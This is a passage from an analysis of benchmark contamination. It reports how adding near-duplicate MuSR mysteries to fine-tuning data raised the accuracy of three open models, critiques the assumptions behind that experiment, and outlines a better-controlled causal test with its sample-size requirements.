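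A second experiment added duplicates at a rate meant to be realistic. The researchers estimated that 4 in 10,000 training texts are duplicates of any given MBPP problem, because 40% of the matches in the top 0.1% were duplicates. They therefore added four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries to a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. The table gives accuracy on 125 other mysteries after ten passes through the data.

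| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model without duplicates fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. The p-values, from under 0.001 to 0.037, reflect variation among questions but not among training runs.

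Calling the rate "realistic" is also generous, because it comes from elementary programming exercises, which are common in training data, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The researchers duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so murder mysteries made up a twentieth of the fine-tuning set. The experiment shows that a modest number of very similar puzzles can raise a benchmark score, but it doesn't measure how much they have raised the scores of released models.

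### What a causal test would need

The experiments so far vary topic, solution, format and quality together. A causal test would keep the test questions fixed, train copies of one model on different texts, and vary topic and solution separately. For the problem about stretches of a binary string, the four kinds of training text could be:

| | Same solution | Different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | the same problem in other words | count the 0s and 1s in a binary string |
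| Different topic | find the most profitable run of days from a list of daily profits and losses | sort a list of names |

If closeness in solution matters more, the problem about profits should help more than the one about counting, although most encoders would probably place it farther away. If topic matters more, the counting problem should help more. All four kinds of problem should have the same length, format and difficulty, with worked solutions from the same source, so that they don't differ in other ways.

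The researchers would also have to measure the cosine between each held-out question and the nearest added text, under several encoders, instead of assuming the distances. A control at 0.4 can't substitute for a close one. A useful second experiment would be to remove texts from a corpus. One model would train without the nearest neighbors of the test questions, and another without an equal number of random texts from the same sources.

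To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference when accuracy is near 50%, the test needs about 1,600 questions per condition, or fewer if every model answers the same ones. MuSR's held-out half had 125. The test also needs several training runs per condition to show how much accuracy varies by chance, and its questions should not be so easy or so hard that all the models get the same score.
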